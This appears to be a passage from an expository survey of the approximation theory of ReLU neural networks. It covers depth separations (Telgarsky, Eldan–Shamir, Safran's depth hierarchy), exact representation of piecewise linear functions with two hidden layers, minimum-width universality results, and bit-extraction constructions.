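*On the algorithmic construction of deep ReLU networks* (2025) describes $x^2$ as a special case with a very compact ReLU form. For $x^3$, however, the gap at the midpoint depends on $a$, so a single sawtooth can't correct all the midpoints at once.

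*Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) describes the network, in which two units per hidden layer compute the next sawtooth and a third carries the running total. Each extra layer divides the error by four, so the depth needed for an error of $\epsilon$ grows only logarithmically in $1/\epsilon$. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) bounds the depth by $\lceil\tfrac12\log_2(1/\epsilon)\rceil + 1$ for a slightly wider network.

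On an interval of length $h$, the best possible straight-line fit to $x^2$ has a worst-case error of $h^2/8$. Ten compositions give an error of $2^{-22}$, and any piecewise linear function needs at least 725 pieces to do as well. A shallow network with one hidden layer needs at least 724 units to produce that many pieces.

| Compositions | Error | Deep: units | Deep: parameters | One hidden layer: units | One hidden layer: parameters |
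| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 15 | 58 | at least 22 | at least 67 |
| 10 | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 30 | 118 | at least 724 | at least 2,173 |
| 20 | $2.3 \times 10^{-13}$ | 60 | 238 | at least 741,455 | at least 2,224,366 |

At an error of about 0.0002, depth saves very little. The saving is large only at high accuracy, and the accuracy in the last row is already beyond standard 32-bit arithmetic, which represents about seven significant digits. But the target is no longer steep. The slopes of the scaled sawtooths halve from one term to the next, and the slope of the whole sum never exceeds 2. So depth also helps with some functions that are not steep.

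### From squares to smooth functions

A network that can square can also multiply. For $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, Yarotsky's method amounts to

$$xy = 2\left[\left(\frac{x+y}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac x2\right)^2 - \left(\frac y2\right)^2\right].$$

Three squaring networks side by side compute the right-hand side. With ten compositions each, they use 90 units and have an error of less than one millionth. If either input is zero, two of the squares cancel and the third is zero, so the output is exactly zero.

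ReLU networks can therefore approximate the squaring units of the earlier examples. Four squaring networks in a row, with 120 units in total, compute $x^{16}$ to within four millionths. Adding and multiplying the outputs of such networks then approximates any polynomial. *Optimal approximation of smooth functions by ReLU neural networks* (2026) still uses these squaring and product networks as standard components.

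For general smooth functions, Yarotsky blended local Taylor polynomials, the method that Hanson and Raginsky later adapted to differential equations. His bumps are trapezoids, which ReLU units can compute exactly, and the product networks multiply them by the polynomials. For functions on $[0,1]^d$ whose values and derivatives up to order $n$ are at most 1 in size, he obtained networks with

$$\text{depth } O(\ln(1/\epsilon)) \quad\text{and}\quad O\!\left(\epsilon^{-d/n}\ln(1/\epsilon)\right) \text{ units}.$$

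The depth is logarithmic, as for $x^2$, but the number of units is not. Like the quadratic neural ODE, the network needs about $\epsilon^{-d/n}$ local polynomials, but it computes them in parallel. Yarotsky notes that one hidden layer of units with a smooth activation can also approximate these functions with about $\epsilon^{-d/n}$ units. For this class of functions, logarithmic depth roughly makes up for the simplicity of the ReLU, but the number of units still grows exponentially with the number of inputs. He proved that ReLU networks of logarithmic depth can't do much better if a single architecture has to serve the whole class. His lower bound is weaker for deeper networks, so it doesn't rule out reducing the width by adding more depth.

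Composition can also save units at a fixed depth by letting a network reuse its parts. If a function of one variable has a slope that never exceeds 1, approximating it to within $\epsilon$ by joining points on its graph with straight lines takes about $1/\epsilon$ units. Yarotsky instead drew a coarser approximation and filled in the details from a small set of standard shapes. The network computes each shape once, using the same units for every interval where that shape appears. This takes four hidden layers and reduces the number of units to about $1/(\epsilon\ln(1/\epsilon))$, although the connections between units now depend on the function.

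If the depth can't grow, the piece count limits what a ReLU network can achieve. A network with $H$ hidden layers and $U$ units has at most $(2U)^H$ pieces along any line, so at least one piece is fairly long, and a curved function bends away from it. Yarotsky concluded that approximating any function with two continuous derivatives, unless it is linear, takes at least

$$c\,\epsilon^{-1/(2H)}$$

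units, where $c$ depends on the function and on $H$. With two hidden layers, making the error 10,000 times smaller multiplies this minimum by ten. For $x^2$, seven more layers of three units achieve the same improvement. Liang and Srikant (2016), in *Why Deep Neural Networks for Function Approximation?*, proved similar results at almost the same time, for networks that combine ReLU and threshold units.

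For functions of many variables, this lower bound is often too weak to show that depth helps. For small enough errors, it exceeds the size of Yarotsky's deep networks only if $d/n < 1/(2H)$. With ten inputs and one hidden layer, the function must have more than 20 bounded derivatives.

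## What one extra layer can save

Counting linear pieces works best for comparing networks of very different depths. Results about a single extra layer are instead based on how the required width grows with the number of inputs $d$. They give a function that networks of some fixed depth can approximate with width polynomial in $d$, while networks with one layer fewer need width exponential in $d$ to approximate it.

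### A function that oscillates with distance

Eldan and Shamir proved the first exponential result of this kind for networks with real-valued inputs. Their target function is nearly radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the length $\|x\|$ of the input vector, and it oscillates as that length changes. A network of depth 3 and width $Cd^{19/4}$ computes it, where $C$ depends only on the activation function. But for one distribution of inputs, every depth-2 network of width up to $ce^{cd}$ has mean squared error at least $c$, where $c$ is a positive constant.

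The depth-3 network is easy to build. Its first hidden layer approximates $x_i^2$ for each coordinate. The sum of these squares is $\|x\|^2$, and the second hidden layer applies a function of one variable to it.

In a network with one hidden layer (depth 2), each hidden unit depends on the input only through one weighted sum $w \cdot x$, so its output is constant in every direction perpendicular to $w$. The Fourier transform expresses a function as a combination of waves, each with its own direction and frequency. A function that varies only along $w$ needs only waves in that direction, which lie on one line through the origin in frequency space. A depth-2 network with $m$ hidden units therefore uses waves on at most $m$ such lines.

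Eldan and Shamir chose an input distribution with density $\varphi^2$, where the Fourier transform of $\varphi$ equals 1 on a ball around the origin and 0 outside it. Under this density, the squared error compares the network's output and the target after each is multiplied by $\varphi$. Multiplying the network's output by $\varphi$ thickens each line into a tube as wide as the ball. The Fourier transform of the target times $\varphi$ is spread almost evenly over all directions, and much of it lies at high frequencies, far from the origin. The part outside the tubes adds error that no choice of weights can remove.

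In high dimensions, the tubes cover almost none of the space. If a sphere has twice the radius of a tube, one tube through its center covers a third of the sphere in two dimensions and 13 percent in three. In 100 dimensions it covers a fraction of about $10^{-31}$, so even a trillion tubes would leave nearly all of the sphere uncovered.

The argument requires almost nothing of the units except that each one depends on a single weighted sum. It therefore holds for every common activation function, even if each unit has its own, chosen to suit the target function. It also holds for weights of any size.

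Few people would want to compute a sum of many oscillating shells. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2016) derived a result for a much simpler target, the function that is 1 inside a ball and 0 outside. The oscillating function is close to a signed sum of such ball indicators, with a number of terms proportional to $d^2$. If moderately wide depth-2 networks could approximate every ball indicator very accurately, their sum would approximate the oscillating function too, which is impossible. Because the errors also add up, this argument only rules out squared errors below about $1/d^4$.

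Safran and Shamir also trained networks on the ball indicator, using 500,000 points in 100 dimensions with lengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. A network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 units reached a lower error than networks with one hidden layer of 100, 200, 400 or 800 units. The widest of these had about 80,000 parameters, compared with about 10,000 for the deeper network. The result is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't show whether the wide networks were unable to represent the function well or training failed to find the right weights.

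### Input distributions, weights and steepness

The distribution that Eldan and Shamir used is also unusual, with heavy tails. Daniely (2017), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks*, used a more natural one. The input is a pair of independent random unit vectors $x$ and $x'$, and the target is $\sin(\pi d^3\, x \cdot x')$. A depth-3 ReLU network of width $16\pi d^5/\epsilon$ approximates the target to within $\epsilon$ everywhere. A depth-2 network with weights bounded by $2^d$ needs at least $2^{c\,d\log d}$ units, for some constant $c > 0$, to reach even a fixed small error.

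Daniely's proof is a few lines long. The target oscillates so quickly that much of it consists of polynomial components of very high degree. The overlap between one unit and the target's components of degree $n$ or more is at most $1/\sqrt{N}$ relative to their sizes, where $N$ is the number of independent patterns of degree $n$ on the sphere. For $d = 10$ and $n = 100$, $N$ is about 680 billion, so the overlap is less than one part in 800,000. A depth-2 network therefore needs either a huge number of units or units with huge outputs that almost cancel, and the limit on the weights rules out the second option.

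Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks under Gaussian Measure*, adapted this approach to the standard Gaussian distribution, perhaps the most natural choice. Their target function is $\sin(4\pi\sqrt{d}\,\|x\|^2)$. A depth-3 network with width on the order of $d^{7/2}$ approximates it to any fixed accuracy, while a depth-2 network with the same limit on its weights needs width on the order of $2^{d/4}/d^2$ once the required error is small enough. If we ignore the constants, the depth-2 width is larger than the depth-3 width only when the number of inputs, $d$, exceeds about 160.

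All of these targets become steeper as the number of inputs grows. At typical inputs, the slope of the Gaussian example reaches about $25d$. This steepness matters. In *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021) proved that a depth-2 network of polynomial width can reach any fixed accuracy if the inputs are uniform on the cube $[-1,1]^d$ and the target's Lipschitz constant stays bounded as $d$ grows. Such functions are close to their average on most of the cube. If the slope never exceeds 1, a network that always outputs the average has a squared error of at most $4/\pi^2 \approx 0.41$, whatever the number of inputs.

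So on the uniform cube, a second hidden layer can save exponentially many units only if the target gets steeper with $d$ or the required error shrinks with $d$. But according to *Every Layer Counts*, Itay Safran, Daniel Reichman and Paul Valiant found an exponential gap in 2025 for a different distribution, with inputs in the unit ball, even when both the steepness and the accuracy are fixed. Their result again assumes a limit on the size of the shallow network's weights.

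### Why larger depths resisted for a decade

These arguments don't extend to networks with a second hidden layer, because units in that layer can depend on all the inputs in complicated ways. Telgarsky's sawtooth didn't help either, because it separates fixed depths only from depths that grow. For ten years, nobody could prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had at least two hidden layers.

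In *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, Vardi and Shamir (2020) studied radial target functions under radial input distributions, with mild conditions on both. They proved that if a network of fixed depth and polynomial width can approximate such a target, then a depth-3 network of polynomial width can too. A separation beyond depth 3 therefore needs a different kind of function.

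Their main theorem shows that proving such a separation could be extremely hard. Suppose that networks of some fixed depth $k'$ and polynomial width can approximate a target, but networks of a smaller depth $k \ge 4$ can't. Then there is a function on bits that threshold circuits of polynomial size can compute at depth $3k'+1$ but not at depth $k-2$. Researchers have tried for decades to find functions like this:

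| Depth $k$ of the shallower ReLU network | What a separation would prove about threshold circuits | Status in August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | Depth 2 is weaker than some larger fixed depth | Open if the weights can be arbitrarily large |
| 5 | Depth 3 is weaker than some larger fixed depth | Open |
| 6 or more | Depth $k-2$ is weaker than some larger fixed depth | Open, with a known obstacle to most proof methods |

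Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich identified the obstacle in the last row. They showed that most known methods for proving limits on circuits can't work against circuits that compute pseudorandom functions, which no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. Threshold circuits of depth 4 can compute functions that researchers believe to be pseudorandom.

The proof by Vardi and Shamir turns the deeper network into a threshold circuit. First it rounds each input coordinate to one of polynomially many values. This rarely changes the output much, because the output is bounded and, as one coordinate varies, piecewise linear with polynomially many pieces. Any very steep piece must therefore be very short, and a random input is unlikely to land near one. Next, the proof carries out the network's arithmetic in binary, using about three layers of threshold units for each original layer. The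 result is a threshold circuit of depth $3k'+1$ between two extra layers, one that converts numbers to bits and one that converts bits back to numbers. If a circuit of depth $k-2$ could compute the same bits, putting it between those two layers would give a network of depth $k$ that approximates the target, contradicting the assumption that no such network exists.

The rounding step requires that most inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin and that their probability not be concentrated in extremely small regions. The theorem also does not cover $k = 3$, so as far as anyone knows, separating depth 4 from depth 3 would not settle a major question about circuits.

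### A hierarchy for every depth

In August 2026, Safran proved an exponential gap between every pair of neighboring depths. For every $k \ge 2$ and $d \ge 2$, there is a target with values between 0 and 1 and slope at most 1, along with a distribution of inputs, such that:

- a ReLU network of depth $k+1$ and width at most $Cd^4$ computes the target exactly, where $C$ is a fixed constant;
- every ReLU network of depth $k$ and width at most $\dfrac{2^d}{2d(k-1)}$ has an average squared error of at least $1/24$, whatever its weights.

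The construction starts from the function $h_0(x) = 1 - |x_1|$ on the cube $(-1,1)^d$, a ridge that a network with no hidden layers can't approximate. Such a network, which has depth 1, can only compute a linear function plus a constant. Its best approximation to $h_0$ is the constant $1/2$, which gives a squared error of $1/12$.

Each further layer places a small copy of the previous function near each of the $2^d$ corners of the cube $\{-\tfrac12, \tfrac12\}^d$. A point drawn from the new distribution is equally likely to fall in any of the copies, and within that copy it follows the old distribution.

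The copies can't sit exactly at the corners, because the hyperplane $x_1 = \tfrac12$ contains half of all the corners, so a single ReLU unit could bend inside half of the copies. Safran therefore shifts every corner slightly so that no hyperplane passes through more than $d$ of them. To compute the shifts, the network first finds, for each of about $d^3$ randomly chosen sets of coordinates, whether the corner has an even or an odd number of negative coordinates in the set. These lists of parities are nearly perpendicular for different corners, and a linear map with small coefficients turns them into suitable shifts. Each parity takes $2d$ units, so the width is on the order of $d^4$.

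Each copy occupies a cube of side $2r$, and $r$ has to be so small that no hyperplane touches more than $d$ of these cubes. Safran uses $r = 2^{-C_0 d^3}$, where $C_0$ is another constant. One hidden layer then computes the map

$$S(x) = \frac{x - \Delta(x) - \tau(x)}{r},$$

where $\Delta(x)$ is the shift and $\tau(x)$ is the original corner. If $q$ is a shifted corner and $u$ is a point in $[-1,1]^d$, then $S(q + ru) = u$. This puts all $2^d$ small cubes on top of each other and enlarges them, much as the tent map does with the two halves of an interval. The remaining layers compute the previous function, so the new target needs only one more hidden layer.

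Now consider a network of depth $k$ and width $w$. Each unit in its first hidden layer bends along one hyperplane, so the whole layer bends inside at most $wd$ of the $2^d$ small cubes. In each of the other cubes, every first-layer unit is either active throughout or zero throughout. The layer is linear there, and we can merge it with the next one. On that cube, the network is therefore no better than one of depth $k-1$ trying to approximate the previous function. Repeating the argument removes one layer at a time. After $k-1$ rounds no hidden layers are left, and the network can't do better than $1/12$ on the original ridge. In each round, the cubes where the first layer doesn't bend make up a fraction of at least $1 - wd/2^d$, so the average over all inputs can't fall below

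$$\frac{\left(1 - wd\,2^{-d}\right)^{k-1}}{12}.$$

For widths up to $2^d/(2d(k-1))$, this is at least $1/24$.

With $d = 60$ and $k = 3$, the theorem compares depth 4 with depth 3. The depth-4 network is at most $C \cdot 60^4$ units wide, or about 13 million times $C$. A depth-3 network must be more than $2^{60}/240$ units wide, or about $4.8 \times 10^{15}$, to get its squared error below $1/24$. For much smaller networks, the formula gives a stronger bound than $1/24$. With a million units per layer, a depth-3 network can improve on a constant output of $1/2$ by at most about one part in ten billion.

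The main limitation is the scale of the inputs. Shrinking the copies makes the function extremely steep, so Safran stretches the input space until the slope is at most 1. This moves the inputs to a distance of at least $2^{c(k-1)d^3}$ from the origin, for some constant $c > 0$. One can instead keep the inputs in the unit cube and accept an exponentially steep target, as in Telgarsky's theorem. The number of binary digits per coordinate needed to locate an input within its small cube is then proportional to $d^3$, which is 216,000 when $d = 60$. Practical networks usually work with 32 bits or fewer, so the hierarchy has little bearing on them.

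The same scale explains how the result avoids the barrier that Vardi and Shamir found. Their proof rounds each input to one of polynomially many values, which is impossible when every input is exponentially far away. If someone proved the same theorem with inputs only polynomially far away, the cases with $k \ge 4$ would solve the open circuit problems. Safran suggests starting with depth 4 against depth 3, where the barrier doesn't apply.

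The theorem settles an older question about depth 3 against depth 2 by giving an exponential gap for inputs in a bounded region, with no limit on the shallow network's weights. Cutting off the tails of Eldan and Shamir's distribution would not have proved this, because a shallow network's entire error might lie in the part removed.

### Two hidden layers can represent every piecewise linear function

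If a ReLU network can be as wide as we like, are there functions that it can compute exactly only with more depth? Every ReLU network computes a continuous piecewise linear function, so the question is how many hidden layers are needed to compute every such function.

In 2005, Shuning Wang and Xusheng Sun proved that every continuous piecewise linear function of $n$ variables is a sum of terms of the form $\pm\max(\ell_1, \dots, \ell_{n+1})$, where each $\ell_i$ is a linear function plus a constant. A network can compute these terms in parallel, so it can compute any such function with only as many hidden layers as it needs to compute the maximum of $n+1$ numbers.

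The obvious way to find the maximum of $n$ numbers is a knockout tournament. Each hidden layer compares the remaining numbers in pairs, using $\max(a,b) = a + \max(0, b-a)$, and halves the number of candidates, so the tournament takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ hidden layers. A single hidden layer can't compute the maximum of even three numbers. For example, $\max(0, x, y)$ has a crease where $x = y > 0$ but none where $x = y < 0$. A ReLU unit bends by the same amount along a whole line, so no sum of units can have a crease that stops partway along a line.

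In 2021, Christoph Hertrich and three colleagues conjectured that the tournament is optimal, so that the required depth grows without limit. Egor Bakaev and colleagues disproved the conjecture in work published in 2026, with a network that finds the maximum of five numbers using two hidden layers instead of three. In July 2026, Rueß, Averkov and colleagues extended this to 12 numbers in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* by having a computer solve large systems of linear equations. In *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, Wang and Basu (2026) independently found different networks for five to eight numbers. They described it as "completely open" whether any fixed number of hidden layers is always enough.

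Two months later, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026) proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that a ReLU network of depth 3, with two hidden layers, can exactly represent any continuous piecewise linear function of any number of inputs.

Their proof translates functions into shapes. A polytope $P$, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon, corresponds to the function

$$h_P(x) = \max_{p \in P}\, p \cdot x.$$

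The maximum of $n$ numbers corresponds to a simplex with $n$ corners, such as a triangle for three numbers or a tetrahedron for four. Adding two functions corresponds to adding every point of one shape to every point of the other, and taking their maximum corresponds to forming the smallest convex shape that contains both. The first hidden layer can produce line segments, whose sums are parallelograms and their higher-dimensional versions. The second layer can join one of these to a separate point, which makes a pyramid.

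Cutting a shape into pieces requires no extra depth. If $P$ is the union of two convex pieces $A$ and $B$, then $h_P = h_A + h_B - h_{A\cap B}$, and the output layer can do the addition and subtraction. It is therefore enough to assemble a simplex from pyramids with positive and negative coefficients. Brunck and colleagues do this up to leftover shapes of lower dimension, which correspond to maxima of fewer numbers. Earlier steps of the same argument already cover those maxima.

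The final step of one of their two proofs divides by $n!$, and some division is unavoidable. As Myrisiotis (2026) recounts in *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth*, Christian Haase, Hertrich and Georg Loho had already proved that the conjecture holds for integer weights. With such weights, computing the maximum of 100 numbers takes seven hidden layers. A later theorem by Gennadiy Averkov and colleagues implies that if a network computes this maximum with two hidden layers, each of the primes 2, 3, 5 and 7 must divide the denominator of at least one weight. This restriction matters less than it may seem, because multiplying all the weights of a two-layer network by a common denominator makes them integers, and the output is then a whole-number multiple of the maximum, which a single division at the end would correct.

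### The price of using only two

Brunck and colleagues determine what two hidden layers can represent, but not how wide those layers must be. Zimmermann (2026) simplified their construction for the maximum of $N$ numbers in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*. In the simplified version, the first hidden layer has $N(N-1)/2 + N + 1$ units and the second has at most $2^{cN\log N}$, for some constant $c$.

For ten numbers, the formulas give 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. A tournament needs four hidden layers but only 31 units in total. The gap may be mostly due to a weakness in the construction. For six numbers, Zimmermann's second layer has 315,872 units, while *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (2026) gives a network with hidden layers of 17 and 41 units. Myrisiotis notes that no known construction with two hidden layers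 has been shown to have polynomial total size. But the best lower bound that Safran reports for depth 3 is only quadratic, so a modest number of units could still be enough to compute the maximum.

For another function, Safran proved that the cost is exponential. The target $g_d$ has values between 0 and 1 and a slope of at most $2\sqrt d$. A depth-4 network with hidden layers of at most $Cd^4$, $2d$ and 1 units computes it exactly. Every depth-3 network that agrees with it throughout the cube $(-1,1)^d$ needs at least

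$$\frac{2^{d-1}}{d}$$

units in its first hidden layer. At $d = 60$, that is about $10^{16}$. The theorem of Brunck and colleagues guarantees that such a depth-3 network exists, but nobody could build it.

Safran starts from the function $\max(0,\, 1 - |x_1| - \dots - |x_d|)$ and picks $2^{d-1}$ points on the edge of the region where it is positive. Near each point, the function has a corner like that of $\max(0,x,y)$, where creases stop, and no depth-2 network can reproduce such a corner. In a depth-3 network, at each of these points, some first-layer unit must bend. Otherwise the first layer would be linear near the point, and merging it with the second would leave a depth-2 network that reproduces the corner. Shifting the points as before ensures that no hyperplane passes through more than $d$ of them, which gives the bound.

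Neither the target nor the inputs here involve the exponential distances or slopes found in the hierarchy. But the proof applies only to exact agreement, and a much smaller depth-3 network might still approximate $g_d$ very closely. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) gives a function of $n$ bits for which allowing a tiny error greatly reduces the resources needed. A network of depth $n+1$ and constant width computes the function exactly, and any network of depth $D$ and width $w$ that does so must have $w^D$ at least proportional to $2^n$. With 60 bits and depth 4, this means a width on the order of 30,000. If an exponentially small error in the output is allowed, threshold circuits of polynomial size and fixed depth can compute the function for every $n$.

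## Replacing width with depth

Reducing a network's depth can require exponentially more width. If reducing width could require an equally large increase in depth, neither would be the stronger resource. Lu, Pu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks*, therefore asked whether some wide ReLU networks can be matched only by narrow networks that are vastly larger. In 2022, Vardi and colleagues proved that a narrow network of moderate size can always approximate a wide one accurately on most inputs. The narrow network must have a minimum width, which depends on the number of input variables.

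### Networks that are too narrow at any depth

Suppose a network has $d$ inputs but only $d-1$ units in its first hidden layer. These units compute $d-1$ weighted sums, so the input can move in some direction without changing any of them. The output is constant along that direction, however many layers follow. *Minimum width for universal approximation using ReLU networks on compact domain* (Kim, Min and Park, 2023) gives $\|x\|^2$ as a function that such a network can't approximate. On the cube $[-1,1]^d$, this function is 0 at the center and at least 1 wherever a line through the center leaves the cube. The network has the same output at the center and at one such exit point, so its error is at least $1/2$ at one of them.

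Width $d$ also fails if we measure the worst-case error. With two inputs, no ReLU network of width 2 can closely approximate the bowl $(x-\tfrac12)^2 + (y-\tfrac12)^2$ on the unit square. Johnson (2018) explains why in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*. If every hidden layer is invertible, the layers can bend and stretch the plane but can't fold it. The output layer is linear, so its contours are straight lines, and undoing the bending can't close a line into a loop. Every contour of the network therefore extends to infinity, while the bowl's contours are circles. ReLU layers aren't invertible, but invertible layers can approximate them as closely as we like, so the conclusion still holds.

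Hanin and Sellke (2017), in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width*, prove the same limit with an argument that gives an explicit lower bound on the error. The points where every unit is positive form a convex region, and the network is linear there. From any other point, a path of constant output leads to infinity. If every unit is positive all along the circle where the bowl has height $1/8$, the network is linear inside that circle, so its output at the center can't be lower than all its values on the circle. Otherwise, a path of constant output leads from the circle to the larger one where the bowl has height $1/4$. In both cases, the network differs from the bowl by at least $1/16$ somewhere in the square.

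Hanin and Sellke prove that one more unit per layer, for a width of $d+1$, is enough to approximate every continuous function with a single output. In their construction, $d$ units carry the inputs from layer to layer and the other holds a running value $v$. Each layer replaces $v$ with the maximum or minimum of $v$ and a linear function of the inputs, which takes a single ReLU unit, as in the knockout tournament.

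*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) describes a three-dimensional version of the obstacle, in which a ReLU network of width 3 must distinguish points on two linked rings. Its output layer can do so only if a flat plane separates the rings after the last hidden layer. Invertible linear layers can't unlink them. A ReLU can push points together but can't move them past each other, and a linear layer that flattens the space makes the rings cross. Once two points coincide, no later layer can separate them. Width 3 therefore fails at every depth, for the ReLU and for every other continuous monotonic activation.

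These limits apply to plain feedforward networks. A residual block can compute $|x| = x + 2\max(0,-x)$, which folds the space, and Ren and Lim show that this is enough to unlink the rings at width 3. Hanin and Sellke point out that width 1 is universal if every layer also connects to the input and the output. A network with a single hidden layer can then be rearranged so that each hidden unit becomes its own layer.

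### How the minimum depends on the error and the inputs

Hanin and Sellke's minimum width of $d+1$ applies to worst-case error on a bounded region, for networks with a single output. Kim and colleagues proved that for average error on a cube, the minimum width for $d$ inputs and $m$ outputs is $\max(d, m, 2)$. A network of width 2 can therefore approximate the bowl on average. Its contours still can't close, but they can leave the cube through channels so thin that the channels add almost nothing to the average error.

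When inputs are unbounded, the natural measure is the total error over the whole input space. Lu and colleagues proved that width $d+4$ is enough for a single output. At width $d$, the total error is either infinite or the same as if the network always output zero. Park, Yun and colleagues (2020), in *Minimum Width for Universal Approximation*, then found that the exact minimum width for $m$ outputs is $\max(d+1, m)$.

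Earlier constructions for several outputs needed at least $d+m$ units per layer because they kept all the inputs while building up all the outputs. Park and colleagues avoid this by packing the digits of all the inputs into one number. The network converts this number into one containing the digits of all the outputs, then unpacks it. Digits jump as the input changes, and a ReLU network has to replace each jump with a steep ramp. This keeps the total error small, but not the worst-case error.

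Park and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with $d=1$ input and $m=2$ outputs need width 3 for worst-case error, although $\max(d+1,m)$ is only 2. If the networks may also use threshold units, whose output can jump, the minimum width for worst-case error is again $\max(d+1,m)$.

| Error | Inputs | Minimum width for ReLU networks | 10 inputs, 1 output | 2 inputs, 2 outputs | 10 inputs, 15 outputs |
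| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | Cube | $\max(d, m, 2)$ | 10 | 2 | 15 |
| Total | Whole space | $\max(d+1, m)$ | 11 | 3 | 15 |
| Worst-case | Cube | $d+1$ for one output, no general formula for more | 11 | 4 | 16 to 22 |

The last row combines several bounds that Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025) list in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*. They also show that for ELU and SELU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU, the minimum width is exactly $2d+1$ when there are twice as many outputs as inputs.

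For average error, the choice of activation matters much less. In *Minimum width for universal approximation using squashable activation functions*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025) prove that the minimum width is $\max(d,m)$ for every analytic activation that isn't linear, unless there is only one input and one output. The result covers nonlinear polynomials, which fail at every width with only one hidden layer. The proof uses depth to turn a gentle curve into a step. For example, the function $(3x - x^3)/2$ leaves $-1$, 0 and 1 fixed and moves the points in between away from 0. Eight applications take 0.1 to 0.998 and $-0.1$ to $-0.998$, so a chain of single units behaves almost like a threshold.

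None of these theorems guarantees that a narrow network of moderate size will suffice. The depth in Hanin and Sellke's construction grows like $(1/\delta)^{d+1}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $\delta$ is a distance over which the target changes by no more than the tolerance. With ten inputs and $\delta = 0.1$, that is on the order of $10^{11}$ layers, compared with $10^{10}$ cells in a grid of spacing $\delta$. Approximating an arbitrary function of many variables takes a very large network with any architecture. To measure the benefit of width itself, we therefore need targets that a wide network of moderate size can compute.

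### What a narrow network has no room for

For every $k \ge d+4$, Lu and colleagues found a network of width $2k^2$ and depth 3 that no network with bounded weights, width up to $k^{3/2}$ and depth up to $k+2$ can approximate arbitrarily well. For $k = 100$, the wide network has 20,000 units per hidden layer, while the narrow ones have up to 101 hidden layers of up to 1,000 units each. When fully connected, the wide network has about 400 million parameters and the narrow ones have at most about 100 million. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a narrow network needs more parameters than a wide one.

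They also trained narrower networks to imitate wide ones with random weights. In the largest test, the target had width 50 and depth 3, and the imitator had width 34 and depth 7. The mean squared error averaged 0.008 over 50 targets, and the worst was 0.03. This is weak evidence, because the imitator was only a third narrower and had more than twice as many parameters.

A deep, narrow network can easily replace a wide network with one hidden layer. It carries the inputs along, computes one hidden unit at a time, and adds each result to a running total. This is harder with two hidden layers, because every unit in the second layer depends on the outputs of all $n$ units in the first, and a narrow network has too few units per layer to store them all.

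A narrow network could recompute a wide network's hidden values whenever it needs them. Vardi and colleagues show that this method exactly reproduces a network with $d$ inputs, width $n$ and depth $L$, for every input, using width $2(d+L-1)$ and depth $(2n)^{L-1}+2$. For 10 inputs, 100 units per layer and depth 3, the narrow network has width 24 and 40,002 layers. But the number of layers grows exponentially with the original depth. If the original network has depth 10 instead, the narrow one needs about $5 \times 10^{20}$ layers.

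### Packing a layer into one number

Their main construction instead stores the outputs of a whole layer in the digits of a single number. Suppose a layer has three units with outputs 9, 6 and 13. In four binary digits each, these are 1001, 0110 and 1101. Written one after another they form 100101101101, which is

$$9 \cdot 256 + 6 \cdot 16 + 13 = 2413.$$

To read the binary digits, the network divides the number by $2^{12} = 4096$, which gives a number $u$ between 0 and 1, and repeatedly applies the tent map $T$. The sawtooth $T^i$ is rising at $u$ if the $i$-th binary digit of $u$ is 0 and falling if it is 1. To detect the direction, the network computes $T^i$ at two points slightly to the right of $u$, $2413.25/4096$ and $2413.5/4096$, and subtracts the second value from the first. The difference is positive if the sawtooth is falling and negative if it is rising. A ReLU unit turns a negative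 difference into 0, and a suitable weight scales a positive one to exactly 1, so the result is the $i$-th digit.

The second value is in digits 5 to 8. The network has to pass the first four digits to get there, and then the calculation runs as follows, with all positions in units of $1/4096$:

| Applications of $T$ | Left point | Right point | Difference | Digit | Value so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
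| 5 | 3,496 | 3,504 | $-8$ | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1,200 | 1,184 | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 2,400 | 2,368 | 32 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 3,392 | 3,456 | $-64$ | 0 | 6 |

In the last column, each step doubles the previous value and adds the new digit, which recovers the 6.

Suppose a unit in the next layer has weights 2, $-3$ and 1 and a bias of $-2$. After reading each value, the network immediately multiplies it by the absolute value of its weight and adds the product to one of two running totals, one for positive weights and one for negative weights. The final totals are $18 + 13 = 31$ and $18$, so the unit's output is $\max(0, 31 - 18 - 2) = 11$.

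The network writes 11 into a new packed number. It then rereads all twelve digits of 2413, which it has kept unchanged, to compute the next unit. Each new result shifts the earlier ones four binary places to the left. If the other two units output 4 and 7, the new packed number is $11 \cdot 256 + 4 \cdot 16 + 7 = 2887$, and the same procedure can start on the next layer. Multiplication makes numbers longer, so the real construction leaves spare digits around each value and removes the least significant digits after every layer.

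Ten units per layer are enough for all of this. Four run the two copies of the tent map, and the other six carry the packed numbers and running totals. Reading the digits of the original inputs takes five units per input, so the network's width is $\max(5d, 10)$, regardless of how wide the original network was. A variant that reads the inputs one at a time lowers the width to $\max(d+2, 10)$ but can require up to $d$ times as many parameters.

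Reading digits this way is a standard technique called bit extraction. *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations* (2026) traces it to 1998 work by Peter Bartlett and colleagues. The 2026 paper's network has width 7 and uses four layers per digit.

### The cost, and what it says about depth

If each value has $c$ digits, computing one unit means reading $nc$ digits. A layer of $n$ units takes on the order of $n^2c$ steps, and $L$ layers take $n^2Lc$.

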